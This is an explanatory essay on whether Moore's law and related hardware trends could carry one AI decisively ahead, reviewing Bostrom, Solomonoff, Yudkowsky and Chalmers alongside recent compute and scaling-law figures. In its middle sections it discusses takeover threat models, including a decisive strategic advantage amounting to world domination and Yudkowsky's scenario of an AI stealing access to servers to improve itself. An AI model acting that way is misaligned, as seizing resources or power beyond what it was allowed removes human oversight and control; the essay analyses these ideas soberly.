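# Hardware growth and strategic advantage: would Moore's law carry one AI ahead of the rest of the world?

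## What grows when hardware improves, and what counts as an advantage?

Computer chips have improved roughly exponentially since the 1960s, and artificial intelligence (AI) depends heavily on them. Companies train and run their leading systems on many thousands of specialised chips at once. Some people argue that hardware growth could therefore put one AI permanently ahead. In its simplest form, the argument is that an AI's capabilities double when chip performance does, so a system with a small lead would only have to wait a few hardware generations before no rival could catch it. The standard reply is that the system's rivals would also be buying the improved chips.

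The slogan packs together three claims:

1. Computing hardware doubles at a steady rate.
2. Doubling an AI's hardware doubles its capability, meaning what it can do on some stated scale such as test scores, speed or length of task.
3. Doubling an AI's capability puts it ahead of other systems.

The first claim could be true and the second false, because chip factories might keep up their pace for decades while AI systems gain only a little from each doubling. Even if both are true, the third does not follow. A system can be twice as capable as it was last year and still not be ahead of its rivals, which may have improved just as much.

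### Moore's law and the quantities around it

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, wrote in a trade magazine that the number of components on an integrated circuit had been doubling every year. He meant the number at which the cost per component is lowest, and he expected the doubling to continue for another ten years. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years from about 1980 onwards, or 41 percent growth a year, and this is what "Moore's law" now normally means. It is a trend in an industry's output, not a law of nature. The 18-month figure often attributed to Moore comes from his Intel colleague David House, who was estimating chip performance rather than the number of transistors.

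Moore's law is about the number of transistors per chip, but people often use the name for any steady growth in computing. This conflates transistor counts with at least four other measures. Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Energy efficiency is the number of operations a chip performs per joule. Installed compute is the total computing capacity in use at a given time, whoever owns it ("compute" is the field's word for amounts of calculation).

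For about three decades the confusion did little harm, because several of these rose together. They did so because of Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard of IBM described in 1974. A transistor shrunk to half its area needs about half the power, so twice as many can fit on the same chip without it drawing more electricity. The smaller transistors also switch faster.

This broke down in the mid-2000s. Transistors kept shrinking, but their power use no longer fell in proportion, so a denser chip running at ever higher speed would have produced more heat than its cooling could remove. An essay on hardware and AI in the magazine Asterisk, published before GPT-5, noted that clock speeds have been flat since 2004. Chip designers used the extra transistors to add processing units that work in parallel.

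According to industry figures reproduced in Asterisk, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011. If that is right, Moore's law in its original sense, which included a condition on price, ended about fifteen years ago, even though the number of transistors per chip kept rising. This difference may help explain why, in September 2022, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, considered the law dead while Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, held the opposite.

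### Why AI chips still improve, and how fast

Training and running a modern AI system consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. That work splits easily into small pieces, so it suits a chip with thousands of slower processing units better than a chip with one very fast unit. The end of rising clock speeds therefore hurt AI less than it hurt ordinary software.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research institute that tracks trends in computing, lists three main sources of recent improvement: better chip architecture, higher transistor density and lower-precision arithmetic. Lower precision means storing each number in fewer bits, such as 16, 8 or 4 instead of 32. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second. Developers found that AI models still work well at lower precision and moved from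 32 bits to 8 or 4. But they can't keep cutting bits for long, and Epoch AI judges that most of the easy gains were gone by 2025.

Epoch AI finds that, at a fixed precision of 16 bits, operations per second per chip have grown 36 percent a year. They double every 2.3 years, slightly slower than Moore's law. In an older Epoch AI comparison, "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief, has performance doubling every 1.08 years, about twice the pace measured at fixed precision.

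Performance per dollar matters more for strategic advantage than performance per chip, since a buyer can take two old chips instead of one new one. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that performance per dollar has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch adds up the computing performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides it by what buyers spent on them, in constant dollars. It measures performance as operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, so a chip doesn't score higher merely for using less precise numbers.

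The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 66 percent, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance rose at only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Twelve quarters with one big change of chip generation are weak evidence for a trend. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. The figures also rely on the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications, which real workloads seldom reach.

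None of this requires chips to get cheaper, and they have not. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its 2016 launch, but it delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so Epoch AI rates it as about 37 times more cost-effective.

Koomey's law is the observation that the energy efficiency of computing, measured in operations per joule, doubles about every 1.57 years. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the fall from about 100 joules per operation in the 1940s to picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in recent accelerators. The pace has since slowed. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the best supercomputers went from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023, which works out to a doubling roughly every two and a half years.

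For AI chips in particular, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that energy efficiency doubles every two years. The institute's 2026 overview repeats the 40 percent but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is inconsistent, because doubling in 2.7 years means growth of about 29 percent a year. In the overview's own example, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. That is a doubling every two and a half years, closer to the slower figure. An estimate of 30 to 40 percent a year is probably safe.

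Energy use per operation may also have a lower limit. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* puts it at around a tenth of a picojoule for standard silicon circuits. By Epoch AI's figures, the H100, Nvidia's 2022 flagship, uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation, which would leave fewer than three further doublings of energy efficiency from that chip. The limit is an estimate and depends on what counts as an operation, but it is a reason not to extend claim 1 indefinitely.

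### Training compute and inference compute

A developer can use better hardware to train models or to run them. Training compute is the calculation used to produce a model, as it learns patterns from a vast body of data. Inference compute is the calculation used to run the finished model. According to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a recent training run for a leading language model takes around 10²⁶ operations and a single reply to a user takes around 10¹⁴, so one training run takes roughly as many operations as a trillion replies. At the three companies Ostrovsky charts (OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai), the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of the spending on research compute. The rest went on experiments, dead ends and models that were never released.

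A new chip doesn't change what a finished model has learned. On hardware twice as fast, the model gives the same answers in half the time. Its operator can use the spare capacity to run more copies, or to run the model for longer on each question. But getting a better-trained model from the new chips requires training one, which takes months and a great deal of money.

Peak operations per second are also a poor guide to inference performance, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips. Asterisk's figures show that over twenty years, peak operations rose 90,000-fold, while the peak bandwidth of ordinary memory rose only 30-fold. When designers address this mismatch, inference capacity can grow faster than raw compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks in many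 steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Better chips and more chips

The most widely reported growth rates are much faster than the chip growth rates in the previous paragraphs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, estimates that installed AI compute had reached the equivalent of about 17.1 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* tracks the computing power of newly sold chips and the compute used to train frontier models, the most advanced of their day.

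| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1.41× | 2 years | Moore's 1975 forecast |
| 16-bit operations per second, per chip | 1.36× | 2.3 years | Epoch AI |
| Performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Installed AI compute, since 2022 | 3.3× | about 7 months | Stanford HAI |
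| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |

The first three rows describe better chips, while the last three also reflect the use of more chips. Most of the difference comes from higher spending. The compute in a training run is the product of the length of the run, the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run uses. Progress in hardware directly raises only the peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49 from price-performance gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth in compute. This is a rough check because the periods do not match exactly, but it suggests that if developers had kept their budgets level, training compute would have grown by about half each year instead of fivefold.

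The growth in the last row of the table comes mostly from investment rather than Moore's law, and investment can slow down. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

### Gains and advantages

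Suppose system A completes 100 tasks an hour, its rival B completes 80, and a new chip doubles the speed of both. A now completes 200 and B 160. A's absolute margin over B has grown from 20 tasks an hour to 40, but its relative advantage is still 25 percent. A's lead time, meaning how long B takes to reach A's present level, has not changed either. If speeds double every two years, it is about eight months both before and after the new chip. If only A gets the chip, A completes 200 tasks an hour to B's 80, and B is more than two and a half years behind.

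A generic hardware gain is an improvement in chips that any buyer can get at about the same time and price. An exclusive gain is one that a single party has and its rivals lack, such as a secret training method or a reserved supply of chips. Moore's law appears to be a generic gain. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design, so all four can benefit when TSMC packs transistors more densely.

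Real cases can fall in between. Google designs its own AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that one of them, the TPU v6e, delivers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average AI chip bought in late 2025. Part of that gap arises because Epoch AI prices the chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas most other buyers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. Outsiders can rent Google's chips, and Google has recently begun to sell some of them. Google's exclusive advantage is therefore largely a lower price, which still gets it more compute for the same budget.

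A relative lead can range from a few weeks to an overwhelming advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough for complete world domination. In the slogan, "the AI wins" has to mean that the AI gains this kind of advantage, and a 25 percent edge over one rival falls far short of it.

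## Why was faster hardware expected to carry one AI past everyone else?

The first writers to link hardware growth to superhuman AI mostly wanted to know how soon machines would overtake people, not which machine would come first. In the basic version of their argument, an AI moves to faster computers as they appear, and in a more dramatic version it also designs them.

### An AI on faster processors

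Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moore's law in the loose sense that processor speed doubles every 18 months, and reported that the latest data suggested a doubling time as short as 12 months. At that pace, computing power grows about a thousandfold in ten years.

Bostrom compared this growth with an estimate of the human brain's computing power. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses that carry a five-bit signal 100 times a second, which comes to roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a far lower figure, 10¹⁴, by working out how much computing it takes to do the retina's job and scaling up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom therefore expected supercomputers to reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher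 one between 2015 and 2024.

Five years earlier, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because of the same steady improvement in hardware.

Bostrom then supposed that somebody had built a human-level AI whose software never improved and which learned no new skills. Processors would still get faster, so after 18 months the owner could move the AI to new hardware, where it "could think twice as fast as its original implementation". A few more upgrades would produce what he called weak superintelligence, a mind with about the same abilities as a human brain but much greater speed. Five upgrades, for instance, would take seven and a half years and let the AI do a month's thinking in about a day.

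The argument is modest and hard to fault given its assumptions. But clock speeds have since levelled off, so new chips make the AI think faster only if its work can be split into parts that run in parallel. Bostrom expected brain-like programs to split well.

But he predicted faster AI, not that one AI would get ahead of the others. He wrote of AIs in the plural and pointed out how easily they could share what they had learned. Once one AI has mastered a field, later ones can load its program or its learned connection strengths and immediately perform just as well. That is a reason to expect a short lead, unless the first AI's owner keeps those files secret.

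In this scenario, humanity falls behind because human brains run at a constant speed and can't be moved to newer chips. Each doubling of hardware therefore opens a gap between machines and people. Applying the same conclusion to two AIs also requires assuming that only one of them gains from the faster hardware, since both run on chips.

### When AIs design the chips

In Bostrom's upgrade scenario, speed doubles on the chip industry's schedule. Other writers asked what would happen to that schedule once AIs did the industry's research.

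Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of machine learning, gave an early mathematical answer in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when the world's human computer scientists do the work. If an equal number of artificial researchers joined them, the cost would halve every two years.

His model has three quantities. The size of the research community, people and machines together, is c. The computing power that a dollar buys is x. Both equal 1 at the start. R is yearly spending on artificial researchers, on a scale where R = 1 buys, each year and at starting prices, as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Then:

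dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

In words, the community grows by the money spent times what the money buys, and the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. The four-year halving time with humans alone fixes A at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Together the equations give:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially and is finite at every date, whereas one that grows in proportion to the square of its size reaches infinity at a definite date. In Solomonoff's model that date comes after about four and a half years if R is 1, eleven years if R is 0.1, and twenty-one and a half if R is 0.01, so a budget a hundred times smaller makes the wait less than five times as long.

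He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. He used ten thousand such machines to stand for the computer science community. They would have cost 100 billion dollars then, but only 100 million after forty years of falling prices. Spending ten million a year from that point on is a tenth of that amount, so R is 0.1, which gives eleven years.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid before that point, and thought research capacity would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. Even this depended on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially. Costs had kept falling because of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and he admitted that his expectation of further ones rested only on faith based on past performance.

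The variable x in his model is what a dollar buys. His artificial researchers become more numerous rather than faster. The model doesn't assume that they form one system or have one owner, and it includes no rivals.

In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff came closer to making a case for a single leader. He suggested that multiplying one machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific productivity by much more than n, because the parts of a machine can exchange information far more fully than scientists can by talking. If he was right, hardware concentrated in one machine would outperform the same hardware spread over many, and the owner of the largest machine would have a more than proportional advantage. But he supported this strong claim only with an analogy to human scientists who communicate well, which is weak evidence.

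Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined faster researchers rather than more of them. In the opening lines of his November 1996 web essay *Staring Into the Singularity*, reposted in Papworth (2005), *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, he restated Moore's law in stages. Computing speed doubles every two years, then every two years of work, and finally every two *subjective* years of work. In the last version, progress depends on how much thinking the designers have done rather than on calendar time. A designer running at double speed does two subjective years of work in one calendar year.

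Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called this a "speed explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers supposed that human-level AIs design new processors and run on them. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The sum never exceeds four, however many terms it has. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, if the pattern could continue.

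Chalmers did not count a mind as more intelligent merely because it ran faster, and he held that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. He also noted that if every two subjective years of work produced a successor twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass any finite level within four years. He accepted that physical law rules this out. He concluded only that human thinking is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so both might go far beyond the human level in a fairly short time.

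### What has to speed up besides the designers

The four-year sum counts only the designers' thinking time, not the months it takes to make chips, deliver materials and run physical experiments. By the tenth doubling, the designers would have about 34 hours to design a new generation of chips, manufacture it and move onto it.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined the researchers as uploads, software copies of human minds, running on the chips that their own factories produce. The scenario also requires everyone who buys the chips or invests in the factories to run on them, because otherwise demand and funding would arrive at the old human pace. Robotic hands and sensors must improve as fast as the chips, the technology must not hit a physical limit, and the uploads must be able to use parallel hardware to think faster. Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit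 realistic" and intended it as a simple illustration of feedback.

In his notation, y is the subjective time that researchers have lived through and t is calendar time. Computing speed grows as e^y and is also the rate at which subjective time passes, so dy/dt = e^y. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), goes to infinity at time C. If speed doubles every two subjective years, y reaches infinity after about 2.9 calendar years instead of four, because the researchers benefit from each small improvement immediately rather than waiting for a full doubling.

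Yudkowsky contrasted this with the ordinary case, in which chip engineers merely use computers. He guessed that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had received machines from 2018, sealed so that they could not study the technology inside, the next doubling would have taken perhaps 17 months instead of 18. If the uploads received chips from six doublings ahead, progress as seen from outside would speed up 64-fold. A commenter objected that engineers could not simulate modern chip designs on old computers at all. Yudkowsky, who acknowledged that he had no figures from Intel, replied that the company could link many old machines together at a tolerable cost, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder.

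A delay that does not shrink changes the result completely. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes 18 months of design and 6 months of manufacturing and testing, and that only the design speeds up.

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Time it takes if everything speeds up | Total so far | Time it takes if six months are fixed | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2× | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
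| 2nd | 4× | 12 months | 36 months | 15 months | 39 months |
| 3rd | 8× | 6 months | 42 months | 10.5 months | 49.5 months |
| 5th | 32× | 1.5 months | 46.5 months | 7.1 months | 65 months |
| 10th | 1,024× | 34 hours | just under 48 months | 6 months | 96 months |

With the fixed delay, there is no limit point. Doubling times fall towards six months and stay there, so the result would be ordinary exponential growth at four times the original pace, not an explosion. That would still be a remarkable change, since a thousandfold gain would take eight years instead of the twenty needed with a two-year doubling time.

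Yudkowsky considered a ten-year stall in which chips stop improving until somebody finds a breakthrough. If thinking is enough to find it, uploads running 32 times faster than people get past the stall in under four calendar months. If progress depends on hands and instruments, their speed limits it, and the calculation has to start from how fast they improve.

Funding may be as serious an obstacle as manufacturing. Bostrom noted in 1998 that a modern chip factory could cost over two billion dollars, that the industry spent 20 to 30 billion a year on research and development, and that this funding would eventually level off. A speed explosion would require money for new factories every few months, and before long every few days. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson complained that the model was "extremely stark" and omitted the usual ingredients of even the simplest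 theories of growth.

### Bostrom's later formula

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated hardware as one influence among several:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, whether from its developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes.

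Hardware affects both parts of the fraction. Cheaper chips lower recalcitrance, because the owner can get more out of the system by buying more of them, without any new ideas. Once the system does much of its own development, faster chips also raise optimization power, because the system gets more of that work done per day.

The pace of growth then depends on recalcitrance. Suppose the system does nearly all the work, and its contribution is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth is faster than exponential and can produce a limit date like Solomonoff's. If recalcitrance rises faster than intelligence, each gain takes longer than the one before.

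Bostrom also discussed a *hardware overhang*, in which far more hardware already exists than a newly invented AI program needs to run. The AI could expand very quickly onto this hardware. But it could do so only once, and an overhang is likely only if the developers had not already been using all the hardware they could get. Developers who find that more computing helps have strong reason to buy it before their system reaches human level.

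The formula describes the growth of a single system. Hardware improvements available to everyone lower recalcitrance for its rivals too, so a lasting lead must come from something else, such as one system contributing so much to its own development that the others cannot match it.

### Why Yudkowsky gave up on Moore's law

In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021. He later marked the essay obsolete and, Chalmers reports, no longer endorsed either the date or the argument from hardware. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he called Moore's law "a red herring". He did not think it could be used to predict when AI would arrive, or that AI depended on the law continuing.

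Yudkowsky's main objection to the speed explosion was that speed is the wrong thing to look at. A chimpanzee has roughly a quarter of a human's cranial capacity, but it can't do in four years what a person does in one. Yudkowsky thought that faster, larger, more numerous and better-designed minds all bring different returns, and that better design, which the speed explosion leaves out, matters most.

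He also argued that software can outweigh hardware. *Anticipating the singularity* (2008), a blog post, repeats his favourite example, a calculation by Geordie Rose of the quantum computing company D-Wave about factoring a 75-digit number. IBM's Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer of 2007, would need ten years with the best method of 1977, while an Apple II from 1977 would need three years with the method of 2007. Thirty years of progress in algorithms therefore sped up this task more than thirty years of progress in hardware. However, factoring is a single, well-defined mathematical task, so the comparison does not show that AI software improves nearly that fast.

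The hardware forecasts had come true, but general AI had not arrived. By October 2005 Blue Gene/L performed 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, well above Moravec's estimate for the brain and within Bostrom's predicted window. Bostrom wrote in a postscript that month that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. The lack of a breakthrough was weak evidence against his forecast, since he had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines, and Moravec's figure may have been too low. Chalmers still concluded in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck and that hardware trends were a poor guide to when AI would arrive.

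Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, emphasized returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional intellectual work an AI gains when it spends some of its work on improving its own computing power or algorithms. In his fast scenario, the first AI with high enough returns rewrites its software, or buys or steals access to far more servers, "without the need to build new chip factories first". The extra hardware already exists, so the AI's lead comes from being first to improve itself quickly rather than from the next doubling of chip performance. Yudkowsky contrasted this with a view he attributed roughly to Hanson, in which any single AI contributes only a tiny share of the world's progress in computer science, so the whole economy speeds up and no one system gets far ahead.

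### The argument step by step

Put together from these sources, the strongest hardware argument for a single leader runs as follows:

1. AIs become at least as good as human chip designers and take over their work.
2. Progress in chips depends on how much thinking the designers do, and factories, materials, experiments and funding keep pace with them.
3. The AIs run on the chips they design, so each generation of chips shortens the time to the next.
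4. An AI that runs much faster is also much more capable.
5. One AI gets the faster chips, and its rivals do not get them or get them too late. *(This is the step from "faster" to "ahead".)*
6. The gap that results is too large for the rivals to close or resist.
7. Therefore one AI passes everyone else and stays ahead.

Bostrom's 1998 argument does not depend on premises 1 to 3, but it still depends just as much on premise 5. It can omit the first three because the chip industry supplies the faster processors, no matter who designs them.

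None of the authors derives premise 5 from hardware growth. In Yudkowsky's 2008 thought experiment, the entire population runs on the new chips, so no one gets ahead of anyone else. After an upgrade, citizens notice only that the planets seem to move more slowly.

Where premise 5 holds, feedback can nevertheless make it very powerful. Suppose project A has AI chip designers six months before project B, and each project keeps its chips to itself. If chip speed doubles every two years, A's chips are always about 19 percent faster than B's. In the speed explosion, A has doubled its speed four times after three and three-quarter years and B only twice, so A is four times as fast. A's speed grows without limit as its fourth year ends, when B is just completing its third doubling. With the fixed six-month delay from the table, A's advantage instead settles at about a factor of two. If A sells its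 chips as soon as it makes them, B's designers can run as fast as A's.

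## Does twice the hardware make an AI twice as capable?

Premise 4 of that argument is that a much faster AI counts as a much more capable one. The slogan is the stronger claim that capability doubles whenever hardware does. Whether that happens depends partly on whether the owner uses the new chips to run the same model faster, run more copies of it or train a better one, because the returns differ a great deal.

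### Running the model faster

Chips that are twice as fast make a trained model run faster, but they don't improve its answers. The owner gets twice as much done only if the model does the entire job.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, covers the case where it was only part. If a share p of a job runs s times faster and the rest does not change, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

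A model might spend eight hours of a ten-hour job working and two hours waiting for a laboratory result. Doubling the model's speed cuts the work to four hours and the whole job to six, a speed-up of 1.67 times. A second doubling cuts the job to four hours, a further speed-up of only 1.5 times. Faster chips don't shorten the two-hour wait, so the total speed-up never reaches five times. The six months of manufacturing and testing in the earlier table slowed the speed explosion in the same way.

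AI research still contains a lot of work that faster chips would not speed up, because people have to do the tasks that AI agents fail at. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update on its use of coding agents, reports that agents working alone succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching runs, and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code for running finished models.

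### Running more copies

Twice the hardware makes an AI twice as capable when the work consists of separate jobs, because a second copy of the model then doubles the output. A company that answers customers' questions, for example, can serve twice as many customers with twice the chips.

Copies of an AI that work on the same project try the same ideas, wait for one another's results and queue for the same test machines, so doubling the copies less than doubles their output. A simple model makes output proportional to n^λ, where n is the number of copies and λ is below 1 for joint work. If λ is one half, twice the copies produce 1.41 times as much, and doubling output takes four times as many copies. The value of one half is an illustration, and a well-organised project might do better.

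Several copies can also attempt the same task, and the owner keeps whichever attempt works. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If two copies tried each task and their failures were independent, at least one would succeed on 71 percent of the tasks. But copies of one model share many weaknesses because they have the same training, so the true figure is probably lower.

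Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt. This is easy when the attempt is a program that must pass a set of tests, but hard when assessing it takes judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Running twice as many copies of the models would have doubled the number of designs the staff had to review, probably without producing a useful one.

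### Training a larger model

A new training run can improve the answers themselves. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates this loss to the compute, data and model size used in training.

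Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. The largest dataset had 23 billion tokens. When they divided compute well between model size and data, the loss followed a power law:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

Here C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. Doubling C multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, a cut of about 3 percent. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings, or about a million times the compute. If those doublings came only from better price-performance, which doubles every 1.7 years, they would take 34 years. Frontier training compute has doubled every 5.2 months, mostly because budgets have grown. At that pace, twenty doublings would take just under nine years.

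Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Text is partly unpredictable, and no model can foresee every word. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore writes the law with a floor, L∞:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^−α

Only the loss above the floor shrinks as compute grows. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving the floor out of a fit can easily make the exponent look less than half its true size.

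Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that today's language models all have the same scaling exponents. One part of the excess loss is inversely proportional to the model's width (how many numbers each layer handles), another to its depth (how many layers it has), and a third to the cube root of training time. Compute is roughly width squared times depth times training time. To shrink all three parts by a factor of k, a developer therefore has to multiply compute by k² × k × k³, or k⁶. If Liu and Gore are right, doubling compute removes about 11 percent of the excess loss.

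Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 and the lowest loss any model could reach is 1.7. If doubling the hardware removes 11 percent of the excess, the loss falls to 1.967, a drop of less than 2 percent. The improvement looks negligible if we count the errors that no model could avoid, but respectable if we leave them out.

Liu and Gore expect near-term gains to come from the coefficients (A in the formula above), which depend on the data and the model's architecture. With an exponent of one sixth, a method that halved A would have the same effect as using 64 times the compute, which would make better methods far more valuable than better chips. But theirs is a position paper, and *From Approximation to Emergence* disagrees with it on the main point. It treats each scaling law as a local fit whose slope can differ between experimental settings.

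Over many doublings, the returns to the different uses of hardware move far apart:

| Hardware | Years needed at 1.7 per doubling | Speed of a job that is 80 percent model work | Joint output of copies, if λ is one half | Loss, with Kaplan and colleagues' exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.7 | 1.67× | 1.41× | 97 percent of the original |
| 32× | 8.5 | 4.4× | 5.7× | 84 percent |
| 1,024× | 17 | 4.98× | 32× | 71 percent |

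### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The scaling laws above describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from existing text. Developers now also use compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also use it during inference, by letting the model reason at length before it answers.

Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, notes that developers find the method harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A model learns little from extra attempts when nobody can quickly tell the good ones from the bad, so how much doubling the compute helps depends on the task.

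OpenAI's prices for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both launched in November 2026, offer some evidence about inference. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the company reported that Sol came within half a percentage point of Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost per task, with both models at their maximum reasoning settings. Paying about five times as much for Astra therefore gets a buyer at most half a point more on this test. That doesn't look like a proportional return, although the comparison involves two different models and price is only a rough guide to compute.

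OpenAI also claims that the new Astra beat its September predecessor by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. At the recent rate, chip performance per dollar rises about 9 percent in two and a half months. OpenAI cut its price per token by 20 percent, so most of the saving presumably came from the model using fewer tokens per task.

### How a small fall in error can change what a model can do

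A 3 percent cut in loss can reflect a large change in a model's predictions, because loss is an average of logarithms. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 13.5 percent. Cutting the loss by 3.4 percent raises this to 14.5 percent. Over a passage of 100 tokens the gains multiply, and the probability the model assigns to the correct passage becomes about 900 times higher. The percentage change in loss is therefore a poor guide to usefulness, although this does not make the model 900 times more useful.

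Errors compound in a similar way over long tasks. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1 percent of its steps finishes a 100-step job 37 percent of the time. With an error rate of 0.5 percent it finishes 61 percent of the time, and with 0.1 percent, 90 percent of the time. A customer who needs the job done nine times out of ten can rely on the agent only at the lowest of these error rates.

If the agent errs on 1 percent of steps, it has an even chance of completing a job of 69 steps. Halving the error rate doubles that length to 138 steps, but removing only 3 percent of the errors lengthens the job by about 3 percent. Something else has to amplify a modest reduction in errors for it to produce a large gain.

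One candidate is the ability to notice and repair mistakes. If the agent errs on 1 percent of its steps but catches 90 percent of the errors, it has an even chance of completing 693 steps. A small improvement in checking, to 95 percent, doubles that to 1,386 steps. This fits *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

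### What would "twice as capable" mean?

Test scores cannot settle whether a model has become twice as capable. A model that goes from 45 to 90 percent has doubled its score, but one that starts at 90 percent cannot, because the maximum is 100 percent. If it reaches 95 percent, it is accurate to say either that its score rose by about a twentieth or that its errors halved.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it isn't limited by the ceiling of any single test. As with degrees Celsius, differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not, so a model with 160 points is not twice as capable as one with 80. The writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon among the models METR has tested.

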